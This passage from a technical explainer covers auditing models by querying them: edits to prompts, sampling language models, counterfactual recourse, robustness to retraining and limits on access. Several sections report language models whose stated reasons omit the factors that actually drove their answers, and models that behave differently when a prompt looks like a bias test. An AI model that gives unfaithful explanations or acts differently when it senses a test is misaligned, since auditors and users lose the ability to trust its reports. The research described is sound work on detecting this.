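In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger study, with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Participants saw a linear model, a decision tree or a mixture of the two, which approximated a neural network. They either predicted the network's output or changed one of six features to reverse it. The second task is close to the loan applicant's third question. Participants did worse at it than at predicting outputs, because they had to reason backwards from the result.

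Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Weights helped most with a model of wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with a less linear model that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. This difference between datasets could partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about which kind was better. A bank would need to know roughly how linear its model is before choosing a kind of explanation for its customers.

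A faithful explanation isn't always the most useful one for what-if questions. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to compare explanations of a function with an overall trend and small wiggles. Robust explanations, which vary little between similar inputs, worked best for predicting the effect of a change. This fits Günther and colleagues' point that the gradient of such a function can miss its overall slope.

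Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to language models that explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) followed Hase and Bansal's design and included human participants. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used other language models as the predictors, and they did no better with the original models' explanations than without them.

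## Language models: editing the prompt and sampling the answer

Suppose the bank also asks applicants for a letter and gives it to a language model, which replies "approve" or "refuse". The loan applicant wrote that she runs her own cleaning business, and she wonders whether being self-employed counts against her. The bank can change that part of the letter to say she works for a cleaning company, then run the model again.

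That is still a what-if query, but a letter has no range of values to sweep, since nothing lies halfway between "self-employed" and "employed". Text has no useful Lipschitz constant either, because the word "not" can reverse a letter's meaning, while ten extra polite sentences may leave it unchanged. So the bank can't extend its results to letters it hasn't tested, but it can make a claim about a fixed list of edits or a distribution of edits, such as everything a certain rewriting program produces. For a distribution, it can draw edits at random and estimate an average or a share, as it did with typing errors, though the program may not write the way applicants do.

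The output is also random. A language model normally draws each word of its reply by chance from the likely next words, so the same letter can get "approve" on one run and "refuse" on the next. One query returns one draw, but the applicant's question is about the approval rate:

$$|\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{edited letter}) - \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{original letter})| \ge \varepsilon.$$

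If the model approves a letter half the time, two runs on the same letter disagree half the time. An analyst who ran each version once would often report an effect for an edit that does nothing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this objection to explanation tests that treat a single run as definitive.

Many providers offer a temperature-zero setting, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word. This removes most of the randomness but also hides changes in the approval rate. For a one-word reply, an edit that raises the chance of approval from 55% to 95% doesn't change the output, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% does. Some providers return the probability of each possible next word, so one query can give the approval rate directly. That doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the answer then depends on the reasoning it happened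 to produce.

### Making and checking the edits

The bank can test a concept in five steps:

1. Name the concept and its new value. Here the concept is employment status, and it changes from self-employed to employed.
2. Write several edits that change only the concept, by hand or with another language model.
3. Show each pair of letters to someone who hasn't seen any results, ask for a list of every difference, and drop the edits that change anything else.
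4. Run the model many times on each version. Alternate between versions, so that an update to the model affects them equally.
5. Compare the approval rates.

It helps to add a dummy edit that rewords the letter without changing her employment status. If the dummy edit moves the approval rate as much as the real edits do, the wording could be responsible for their effect. *Would this change your answer?* gives an example of such instability, a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt.

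Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a simple example of an edit with a large effect. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Across 100 runs, the model picked the younger candidate 74% of the time. When they swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it picked the younger candidate only 30% of the time. The drop of 44 percentage points has a 95% margin of about 12 points either way, so noise can't explain it. But they discarded runs in which the model refused to choose, so this test would miss an edit that only made refusals more common.

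### How many samples per version

Suppose the model approves the applicant's original letter 50% of the time and the edited letter 60% of the time. The bank wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a textbook approximation gives the number of runs per version:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

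| Rate before the edit | Rate after | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

So the bank needs 385 runs of each letter, or 770 in total, to answer one question about one applicant. (She would gain more by sending the same letter twice than by making the edit. The chance that at least one of two runs approves the original is 75%.)

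The total grows quickly with the number of edits and letters. To test five concepts in each of 100 letters, with two edits per concept, the bank needs eleven versions of each letter, including the original. That takes 4,235 runs per letter, or 423,500 for all 100. *Would this change your answer?* quotes prices for Claude Opus of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A run with 600 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs $0.008, so the whole audit costs about $3,400. The audit also makes 1,000 comparisons, so it would produce about 50 false alarms even if no edit had any effect. The bank should rerun any edit that seems to matter, using fresh samples.

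An audit of the average effect is much cheaper. The bank can take 385 letters at random and run each version of each letter once. With ten edits, that takes 4,235 runs and costs about $34. But an average can hide opposite effects, as in the depression trial, so the applicant can't learn from it how the edits affect her own letter.

Large effects need few samples. *Would this change your answer?* describes a program that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real conversations, then tries 5 to 15 edits to find the cause, sampling 30 responses per version. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short script with a function that takes two numbers, `max` and `min`, and returns a random number. It misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the two numbers `a` and `b`, the model made the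 mistake in 1 of 30.

With thirty responses, a rise from 50% to 60% would be detected only about one time in eight. The study therefore counts an edit as effective only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective only if it moves it by at most 15, leaving out the cases in between. This gives reliable labels for a benchmark, but the applicant may care about an effect that the study leaves out.

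### Edits compared with other methods

Researchers have judged explanation methods against edited texts since at least *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of short restaurant reviews covering four concepts. For each test review, a person wrote a version with one concept changed, and the difference between a model's outputs on the two versions served as the concept's true effect. Many popular explanation methods estimated these effects badly, often no better than simple matching, which compares the model's output on the original review with its output on another existing review that has the new value of the concept.

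Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the human writers with a language model, which they told to change one concept and keep certain related concepts fixed. These edits gave very good estimates, but writing one for every input took a lot of computation. A more refined form of matching needed far less and still beat many other methods.

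Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about generated edits in a more recent benchmark, *LIBERTy*. They built three sets of texts: interviews with nurses, descriptions of symptoms and personal statements for job applications. For each set, they specified a causal model of how each concept depends on the others and on chance. In the personal statements, for example, gender affects education and work experience. They drew values from the causal model and had GPT-4o write a text that contained them, following a given template and author profile. To make the altered version, they changed one concept, recalculated everything that depended on it using the same chance values, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and profile.

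They then tested several methods against the measured effects on five models. A perfect method has an error of zero. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained for the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
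| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internals | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two benchmarks' reference texts were made. In *CEBaB*, people changed a few words of a review, which a language model can imitate well. In *LIBERTy*, changing one concept can change others and produce quite a different text.

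The applicant wants to know what the model would do with her own letter if one fact in it were different, and running the model on the edited letter answers that directly. *LIBERTy* instead measures what the model would do with the letter that someone like her would have written if she had always been employed, which might also describe a longer credit history and a steadier income. A minimal edit approximates that letter poorly, but it's the right test of whether self-employment itself counts against her in the bank's model.

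The scores are also a little unfair to the edits. Toker and colleagues tried four ways of instructing Gemini and chose the one that mentioned which other concepts could change as a result. They call it the best of the four, but in their own comparison, telling Gemini to keep everything else fixed gave a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order score (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is much too small for the edits to overtake the best matching method. However, that method has an advantage when the model being explained is a DeBERTa network, because it uses a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same labels. Its error is 0.16 in that case and 0.48 when the model is GPT-4o, where the edits have an error of 0.58.

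*LIBERTy* also tested ConceptSHAP, an attribution method that gives Shapley scores to concepts. Toker and colleagues list the three most influential concepts for a few combinations of model and dataset. In the two cases listed for ConceptSHAP, it found one of the three. Generated edits found two of the three in each of their cases, so even an editor that did badly on single texts was more useful for identifying the concepts that matter overall.

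### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A language model can also explain its own answer in words, and most users will read that explanation before they think to run an edited prompt. In the nurse example, about 85% of GPT-3.5's explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills and more than 60% mentioned their ages, but none mentioned their gender.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write edits that replaced or removed each one. They ran the model being tested 50 times on every version and measured how much each edit changed its answers and how often its explanations cited each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that have large effects.

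| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each score comes from 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models could easily be wrong. The individual cases are more informative. One question is which of two men is generally incompetent, a rich man checking an oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o's answers depended mainly on the mention of wealth (an effect of 0.64), but its explanations never cited wealth and always cited what the men were doing (an effect of 0.03).

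These effects are measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of answer rates, which can't be negative, so noise always makes them look larger. With four equally likely answers and 50 runs per version, a direct calculation would give an average of about 0.06 for an edit that did nothing. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by analysing all the questions together, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. An effect of 0.64 doesn't depend much on that assumption, but an effect of 0.04, among the largest for GPT-4o in one medical example, does.

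Changing one concept at a time can also make an accurate explanation look unfaithful. Suppose two symptoms in a medical question each point to the same diagnosis. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to have an effect, even though an explanation that cites both is correct. Removing both together avoids this problem. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest that future work change several at once.

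Asking a model for its reasons also edits the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking for an explanation made a model's answers less accurate. If the bank asks its model for reasons only during an audit, it should check whether the request changes the approval rates.

A model can also propose the edit itself. The bank asks it to change the applicant's letter just enough to reverse its own decision, then runs the model on the edited letter. According to *Mind the Gap*, these suggestions don't always change the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of suggestions that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and that the suggestions stayed close to the original text. That trend can't continue for long, since eight doublings would raise the share from 4% to 100%. *Are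 self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the results depend heavily on the model and the dataset, so the bank would have to test suggestions from its own model. A few dozen runs are enough to confirm a suggestion with a large effect.

### Predicting answers from explanations

An explanation can leave out some causes and still help people guess what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. For each question, they picked a second record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer for the second record, once without its explanation of the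 first answer and once with it.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since the predictors were often right already, Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

This ranged from 11% to 37%, so for the best models, explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' mistakes. This result favors explanations much more than the faithfulness scores above, and it comes from newer models and 7,000 pairs of questions instead of 60 questions.

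The true benefit could be larger still, because each model answered each question only once. If a model answers "yes" to the second question 80% of the time, no predictor can be right more than 80% of the time on average. An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would then have produced the largest possible improvement, but its normalised gain would be only 33%.

Explanations also misled the predictors. Between 5% and 15% of the time, all five were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. A single answer to each version can't show whether gender or chance made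 the difference, but asking each one a few dozen times would.

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. *Would this change your answer?* found no sign of such knowledge. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and each model was no better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. Both results could be right, because these were small models that answered yes or no after training, while Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations, including some from larger models.

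Language models are inexpensive predictors, but they may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's job from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes without any information about it. Adding explanations, including LIME scores, slightly raised the scores of three predictors and lowered the fourth's.

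Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" doesn't solve this. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only revealed which label stood for which class, and it beat every real method they compared it with. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring how much a predictor improves when it is given the explanation. But an explanation's score on this measure can fall because the model has become easier to predict without it. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training that made a model behave more consistently with its stated rules also raised the accuracy of predictors that hadn't seen the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanation to add.

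In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from three tools that read a model's internals failed to help predictors. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor made no difference. The tools usually detected both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When the detail did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit statement of this only 0.6% of the time.

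Anyone who can run the model can run it on the edited prompt and get the answer without a predictor. This is why the study restricted its predictors to reading, so they could not run the model themselves.

### Edits that change more than intended

One edit rarely isolates a concept. Renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` removes the suggestion of a range, but it also makes the names shorter and less descriptive. The investigation therefore also tried "upper" and "lower", which still led to the mistake, and "multiplier" and "offset", which suppressed it. These results rule out length and descriptiveness as the cause. In the applicant's letter, "I work for a cleaning company" may suggest a steady income as well as employment, so the bank could add an edit that keeps her self-employed but mentions a long contract with a regular client.

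A language model that writes edits may also change the tone, add details or fail to make the change. To check the texts in *LIBERTy*, 13 people looked for the concept values that GPT-4o was supposed to include. They found 94% of them on average, but only 85% in the personal statements, which contain sensitive concepts such as race. Failed edits make effects look smaller. If 15% of edits leave the concept unchanged, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 8.5.

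Mayne and colleagues object to changing only one concept at a time, because a model may combine several and the edited text may describe something implausible. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They avoid this by using pairs of real records. But if two features differ and the answer changes, nobody can tell which feature was responsible, so the pairs can test predictions but can't show whether a single feature, such as self-employment, matters.

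### Models that recognise a test

The question about the two men and the bake sale looks like a test of prejudice, and a model trained on many such questions may respond to that resemblance. When the text included the men's wealth, all three models that Matton and colleagues tested almost always answered that it was impossible to tell who was incompetent. When the wealth was removed, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the models' explanations never mentioned.

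An audit that states a sensitive fact openly may therefore miss a bias that appears when the fact is only implied. A bank testing for sex discrimination should try edits in which only a first name or a mention of maternity leave reveals the applicant's sex. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacted less to gender in personal statements than the three models trained on the data did, and suggest safety training is the reason. But in the nurse interviews, changing a nurse's race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any other model in the study.

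The bank can check whether the model recognises a test by editing the signs of one. It can remove words such as "hypothetical", replace a tidy template with a real letter, and see whether the approval rates change. If they do, the results from the tidy template are a poor guide to real decisions. If they don't, the model may still recognise both versions as tests. *Would this change your answer?* gives whether a model recognises a test as an example of a question for which no clean edit exists, at least when the model doesn't mention the test in its response. Developers have looked for such recognition with tools that read a model's internals, but similar tools have failed on questions that edits can answer, which is a reason for caution.

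The safest approach is to start with letters from real applicants, change one detail in each, and submit them like any other letter.

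## Where answers from queries go wrong

The answer to a query is the model's own output, so it is always correct for the input queried. Mistakes come from applying it to a different case, such as a person whose other circumstances have also changed, or a version of the model that the bank hasn't trained yet.

### Inputs that never occur

Varying the length of a person's account history while keeping their age fixed can describe someone who doesn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model still returns a score, but no real applicant will ever receive it.

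Such a score also depends partly on chance in training. The data determine a model's outputs only for people like those it was trained on, so equally accurate models can give very different outputs for anyone else. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of classifier trained on the same data, including boosted trees and neural networks, and relates their disagreement to an estimate of how common similar inputs were. On the Adult census data, disagreement rose sharply as inputs became rarer. On HELOC, a set of home equity credit records, the trend was similar but less regular.

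The impossible part of an input can be hard to spot. Tan and colleagues mention pH and conductivity, which are physically linked. If an analyst drops conductivity because it barely helps the predictions, a program can recommend a large change in pH without anyone noticing that the conductivity no longer fits.

SHAP and LIME also run the model on impossible inputs. SHAP does this when it combines an applicant's entries with those of a very different applicant, and LIME does it when it greys out patches of a photograph. In a sweep, an analyst can see the impossible rows and delete them, but a SHAP score is an average that already includes the model's outputs on them.

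Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP avoids these combinations by taking stand-in values from people who match the applicant, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. For example, if people in an applicant's postcode earn less than average, revealing the postcode lowers her expected income and therefore the model's expected output, even if the model never uses postcodes.

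Actionability constraints remove impossible forms from a set of queries. For forms that are possible but strange, the bank can train a few more models on the same data and query them all. If their predictions match for real applicants but differ for the altered form, the answer depends on which model the bank trained. Someone without the data can at least ask whether a person with the details on that form exists.

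The bank shouldn't delete an input just because it is rare. Tan and colleagues warn that a filter for unusual inputs could remove the queries that matter most to groups that rarely appear in historical data. Some questions also require unrealistic inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a feature at all can use any pair of forms, and a fraudster can submit whatever the bank's checks let through.

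### When one change causes others

Even if every form in a sweep is realistic, the applicant may not be able to get from her own form to the one that works. Suppose the toy loan model also added 0.01 for each year in her current job, and she had been there for four years:

$$f = 0.16 + 0.01 \times \text{income} - 0.005 \times \text{debt} + 0.01 \times \text{years in job}.$$

With an income of 30 thousand and a debt of 16 thousand, she still scores 0.42. A sweep of her income shows that 38 thousand would raise her score to 0.50. She finds a new job that pays 38 thousand, but changing jobs resets her years in the job to zero, and the bank refuses her again with a score of 0.46. She would have needed either a new job that paid 42 thousand or a raise to 38 thousand in her old one.

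Linked changes can also make things easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves her if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \ge 225{,}000.$$

She is 25,000 points short. If she changes only one entry, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to her balance. Because the balance counts five times as much as salary, that dollar brings her 2.5 points closer instead of 1, and a raise of $10,000 is enough. The plain query gave $25,000 because it held her balance fixed.

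To find this answer, the bank has to work out how the rest of the form responds before it queries the model:

1. Find the part of each entry that the other entries don't explain. Her balance is $2,500 more than 30% of her salary.
2. Set the entry she plans to change to its new value, here a salary of $85,000.
3. Recompute every entry that depends on it and keep the unexplained part. Her balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.
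4. Query the model on the new form, which reaches 225,000 exactly.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a recommendation is guaranteed to work only if no other feature depends on them. Otherwise, the person following the recommendation may do more than necessary or fail to get the result she wants. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to raise its predicted yield. Higher ground is also cooler, so the prediction may not improve.

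This method needs a causal model, which the bank can't get by querying its own model, because queries show how the score responds to salary and balance but not how a person's balance responds to her salary. The method also assumes that no hidden cause affects several entries at once. If the bank is unsure that she would save 30% of a raise, it can try a range of values. She needs a raise of $12,500 if she saves 20% of it and about $16,700 if she saves 10%. The bank can then give her the range or the higher, safer figure.

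### Improving the score without improving the person

A change can raise an applicant's score without making her any more likely to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers with a model, which has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree makes a person a better engineer, but activity on GitHub is mostly a result of being one, and software can fake it with automatic daily entries. A query shows how each change would affect the score, but not whether it would make the applicant a better engineer.

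If many rejected candidates follow the advice and fake their activity, that activity stops being a sign of skill. The company's next model, trained on the new data, will give it less weight, so people who followed the advice may be rejected again.

König and colleagues tested this with a model of college admissions based on predicted first-year grades. They compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, a causal method in the style of Karimi and colleagues, and a method that recommends only changes expected to improve the person's actual grades. After the applicants had acted and the college had refitted its model, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for the first two methods and stayed the same for the third. The size of the drop reflects the design of the test, which made a symptom of good grades easier to change than a cause, so a bank can't assume that its own advice would fail as often.

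Real improvement doesn't always protect people either. In a constructed example from the same paper, the company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified. If they all get degrees, 18% become qualified, compared with 55% of the people who already had one, but both groups now have the same profile. If the newcomers make up 20% of the data for the next model, fewer than half of the people with that profile are qualified, and the company rejects all of them, including the original graduates. By the paper's formula, a share of 8% would be enough to cause this.

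These effects occur only when many people act on similar advice. One applicant who pays off a loan won't change the bank's next model. The bank advises thousands of people, so it should recommend changes that probably help them repay, such as reducing debt. It has to follow the borrowers who made those changes to find out whether the changes helped.

### After the model changes

A loan applicant who is told to pay off debt may need a year to do it, and by then the bank may have trained a new model. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often such recommendations still work after the model changes. For each of four datasets, they trained five neural networks and made 200 changed versions of each. The changes were a new random seed, resampled or additional data, a different architecture, or slightly altered parameters. Recommendations from the Wachter method,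 which looks for the nearest input with the desired decision, still worked on 52% to 68% of the changed versions, depending on the dataset.

Retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of the networks' decisions on ordinary test cases. Recommendations fail far more often because the smallest successful change moves a case just across the boundary between refusal and approval. If the boundary then shifts even slightly the wrong way, the change no longer works.

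Several methods look for safer recommendations further from the boundary. In the table, "valid" is the share of changed models for which a recommendation still works, counting only recommendations that worked at first. "Distance" is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Extra work | Breast cancer: valid | Breast cancer: distance | HELOC: valid | HELOC: distance |
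|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | none | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved person in the data | none | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 1,378 altered copies of the network per test | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 32 retrained models | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX | 1,000 queries per test | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |

RobX needs only the current model and some past records, so it suits someone with little access. It queries the model on 1,000 slightly varied copies of a recommended form and computes the average score minus the standard deviation. If the result is below a pass mark, RobX moves the recommendation towards a person in the data who passes. RobX had the best results in this comparison, but it gives no guarantee, and someone has to choose the pass mark for each dataset. On HELOC, its recommendations were also more than twice as far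 from the original form as Wachter's.

BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024), does give a guarantee. The bank first specifies which updates it expects, such as retraining on resampled data, then trains 32 models that way and queries each on a proposed form. From the number that approve, BetaRCE computes a lower limit on the share of all such models that would approve. If all 32 approve, the limit is about 94% with 95% confidence. If one refuses, the limit drops to about 88%, so a 90% guarantee requires all 32 to approve. A 99% guarantee would take about 190 models.

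The bank can reuse the 32 models for every applicant. Checking a form then takes 33 queries, including one to the current model. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's set-up, the search tries 100 forms per round. A round can therefore take 3,300 queries, but half of the searches finished within 0.016 seconds on a laptop. An outsider can't use this method because it requires the training data.

In one test by Stępka and colleagues, recommendations with a 90% target survived only 88% of the time. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the 95% confidence level. The search may also contribute, because it checks many forms against the same 32 models and can settle on one that passes by luck. The bank could avoid this by testing the final recommendation on newly trained models. APΔS similarly uses a fresh sample for its last check.

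A guarantee covers only the kind of update that the bank specified. APΔS makes small random changes to a network's parameters, and on the breast cancer data its recommendations remained valid after 94% of such changes but after only 11% of retrainings from a new random seed. No method in the table guarantees a recommendation if the bank becomes stricter after a recession, unless someone includes that possibility among the expected updates.

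Other recent methods differ mainly in how they describe the future models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator of recommendations once, using a set of plausible retrained models. The bank can then choose how high the models' average approval probability must be without further training. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes some methods that give a guarantee for a whole set of recommendations and others designed for random forests.

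The methods that hold up best under retraining usually require more of the applicant, although APΔS required smaller changes than Wachter on both datasets in the table. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that this can be unfair. The applications most likely to stay approved resemble the many that lenders have approved before, which mostly came from the majority group. On most of the datasets they studied, recommendations that survived retraining more often also came with a larger gap between groups in the burden of getting approved, a measure that combines how much applicants must change with how often their group is refused.

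They suggest that the bank share the work. Many different models can be about equally accurate, so the bank can train several and deploy one that keeps its past promises. If a share $p$ of such models would approve the applicant's new form, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen models does is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 60%, choosing among three models raises her chance from 60% to about 94%. But the bank has to deploy one model for everybody, and the model that keeps her recommendation valid may invalidate someone else's. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models helped most when about half of the recommendations would otherwise have stayed valid, and it didn't always keep all of them valid.

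A bank could also promise to judge the applicant by the old model for a year. This requires no extra queries, although the bank would have to approve some loans that its new model scores as too risky.

People outside the bank may not know when the model has changed. To check, they can keep a fixed set of forms and resubmit them later. If an update changes 5% of decisions, 59 randomly chosen forms have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the bank returns exact scores, one or two forms are usually enough.

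### Limits on access

Outsiders may have to pay for each query or wait between queries. At 60 queries a minute, the 423,500 runs in the audit of 100 letters to a language model would take almost five days. The provider could update the model in that time, so an auditor should spread the runs for each version of a letter evenly over the whole period.

Rounded scores cause a less obvious problem by hiding small differences. Suppose the bank had rounded the 20 scores in the debt sweep to two decimals. All the scores for debts between $14,875 and $17,125 would be 0.42, and the small rise around her present debt would disappear. The largest visible change would be 0.01, but the true change could be up to 0.02, or 0.025 with the margin for debts between queries. That is still well below the 0.08 she needs, so the answer about approval would stand. But the bank could no longer prove that lower debts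 do better on average, because the two averages would be 0.425 and 0.416, and the rounding and the gaps between queries could together account for a difference of 0.015.

More queries can recover part of what rounding hides. The rounded score changes from 0.43 to 0.42 between $14,625 and $14,875. Eight queries, each halving that interval, locate the change to within a dollar. If the unrounded score is continuous, it equals 0.425 at that point.

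If the bank returns only "approved" or "refused", the Lipschitz constant no longer helps. A score of 0.42 and a limit of 0.04 per $1,000 rule out approval for any debt within $2,000 of the one queried. A bare refusal could mean a score of 0.42 or 0.4999, so it rules out nothing nearby. Repeatedly halving the range still works if the decision changes only once within it. An applicant refused at an income of $30,000 and approved at $40,000 can find the income where the decision changes to within $100 with seven more queries.

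Providers restrict access partly because they worry that people will copy their models. Copying a simple model takes very few queries. An applicant can submit her own form, then the same form with $1,000 more income, and then with $1,000 more debt. The original toy loan model returns 0.42, 0.43 and 0.415, which is enough to work out its whole formula. The bank can't tell from the queries alone whether she is trying to copy the model, because they are also ordinary what-if questions.

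Rounding the scores wouldn't prevent copying, because she could ask about larger changes. Clearing her debt of 16 thousand raises her score by 0.08 to 0.50, which is 0.005 per thousand. Here, rounding interferes more with honest questions about small changes than with copying.

A complex model takes more queries to copy, but an applicant may need to copy only how it treats forms similar to hers. The program by Tan and colleagues trains a stand-in for a group of black-box models and corrects it only in the regions where the search for recommendations ends up. The share of recommendations that worked soon levelled off as the number of correcting queries grew. An applicant with such a stand-in could search it as often as she liked and query the real model only to check the result.

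A bank could therefore allow each customer a fixed number of queries on altered versions of her own form. Customers could still pool their answers to copy the whole model, but this would be slower. Twenty queries are enough for a sweep like the one on debt. An auditor needs more queries, which the bank could provide under a confidentiality agreement.

A provider may also give an auditor different answers from those it gives the public. To know whether the audit describes the model that makes the real decisions, the auditor would need independent access to that model.

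### Judging a reported query study

A study can make a method look better by leaving out its failures. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, 73% of one method's recommendations for a wine dataset worked on the original model, and 93% of those still worked after the model changed. A person who asked for a recommendation therefore had about a 68% chance, not 93%, of getting one that worked both before and after a change. Kostrzewa and Zięba want studies to report these shares separately, along with how large a change the recommendations require, and to test recommendations on models that weren't used to produce them.

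For query studies in general, a reader can use this checklist. The last column fills it in for the debt sweep.

| Item | What the study should state | The debt sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The output of interest and the smallest change that counts | Can the score change by 0.08? |
| Range | The limits, and whether someone set them before the first query | $13,500 to $18,500, set in advance |
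| Inputs | How the analyst chose them, and whether such people exist | One applicant's form with 20 evenly spaced debts |
| Number of queries | The total, including failed and discarded runs | 20, none discarded |
| Assumptions | Anything the conclusion needs beyond the outputs | At most 0.04 per $1,000 of debt; nothing else on the form changes |
| Model version | Its name or date, and any later checks | The network in use that day, not rechecked |
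| Raw outputs | Every output, with its rounding | 20 scores to three decimals |
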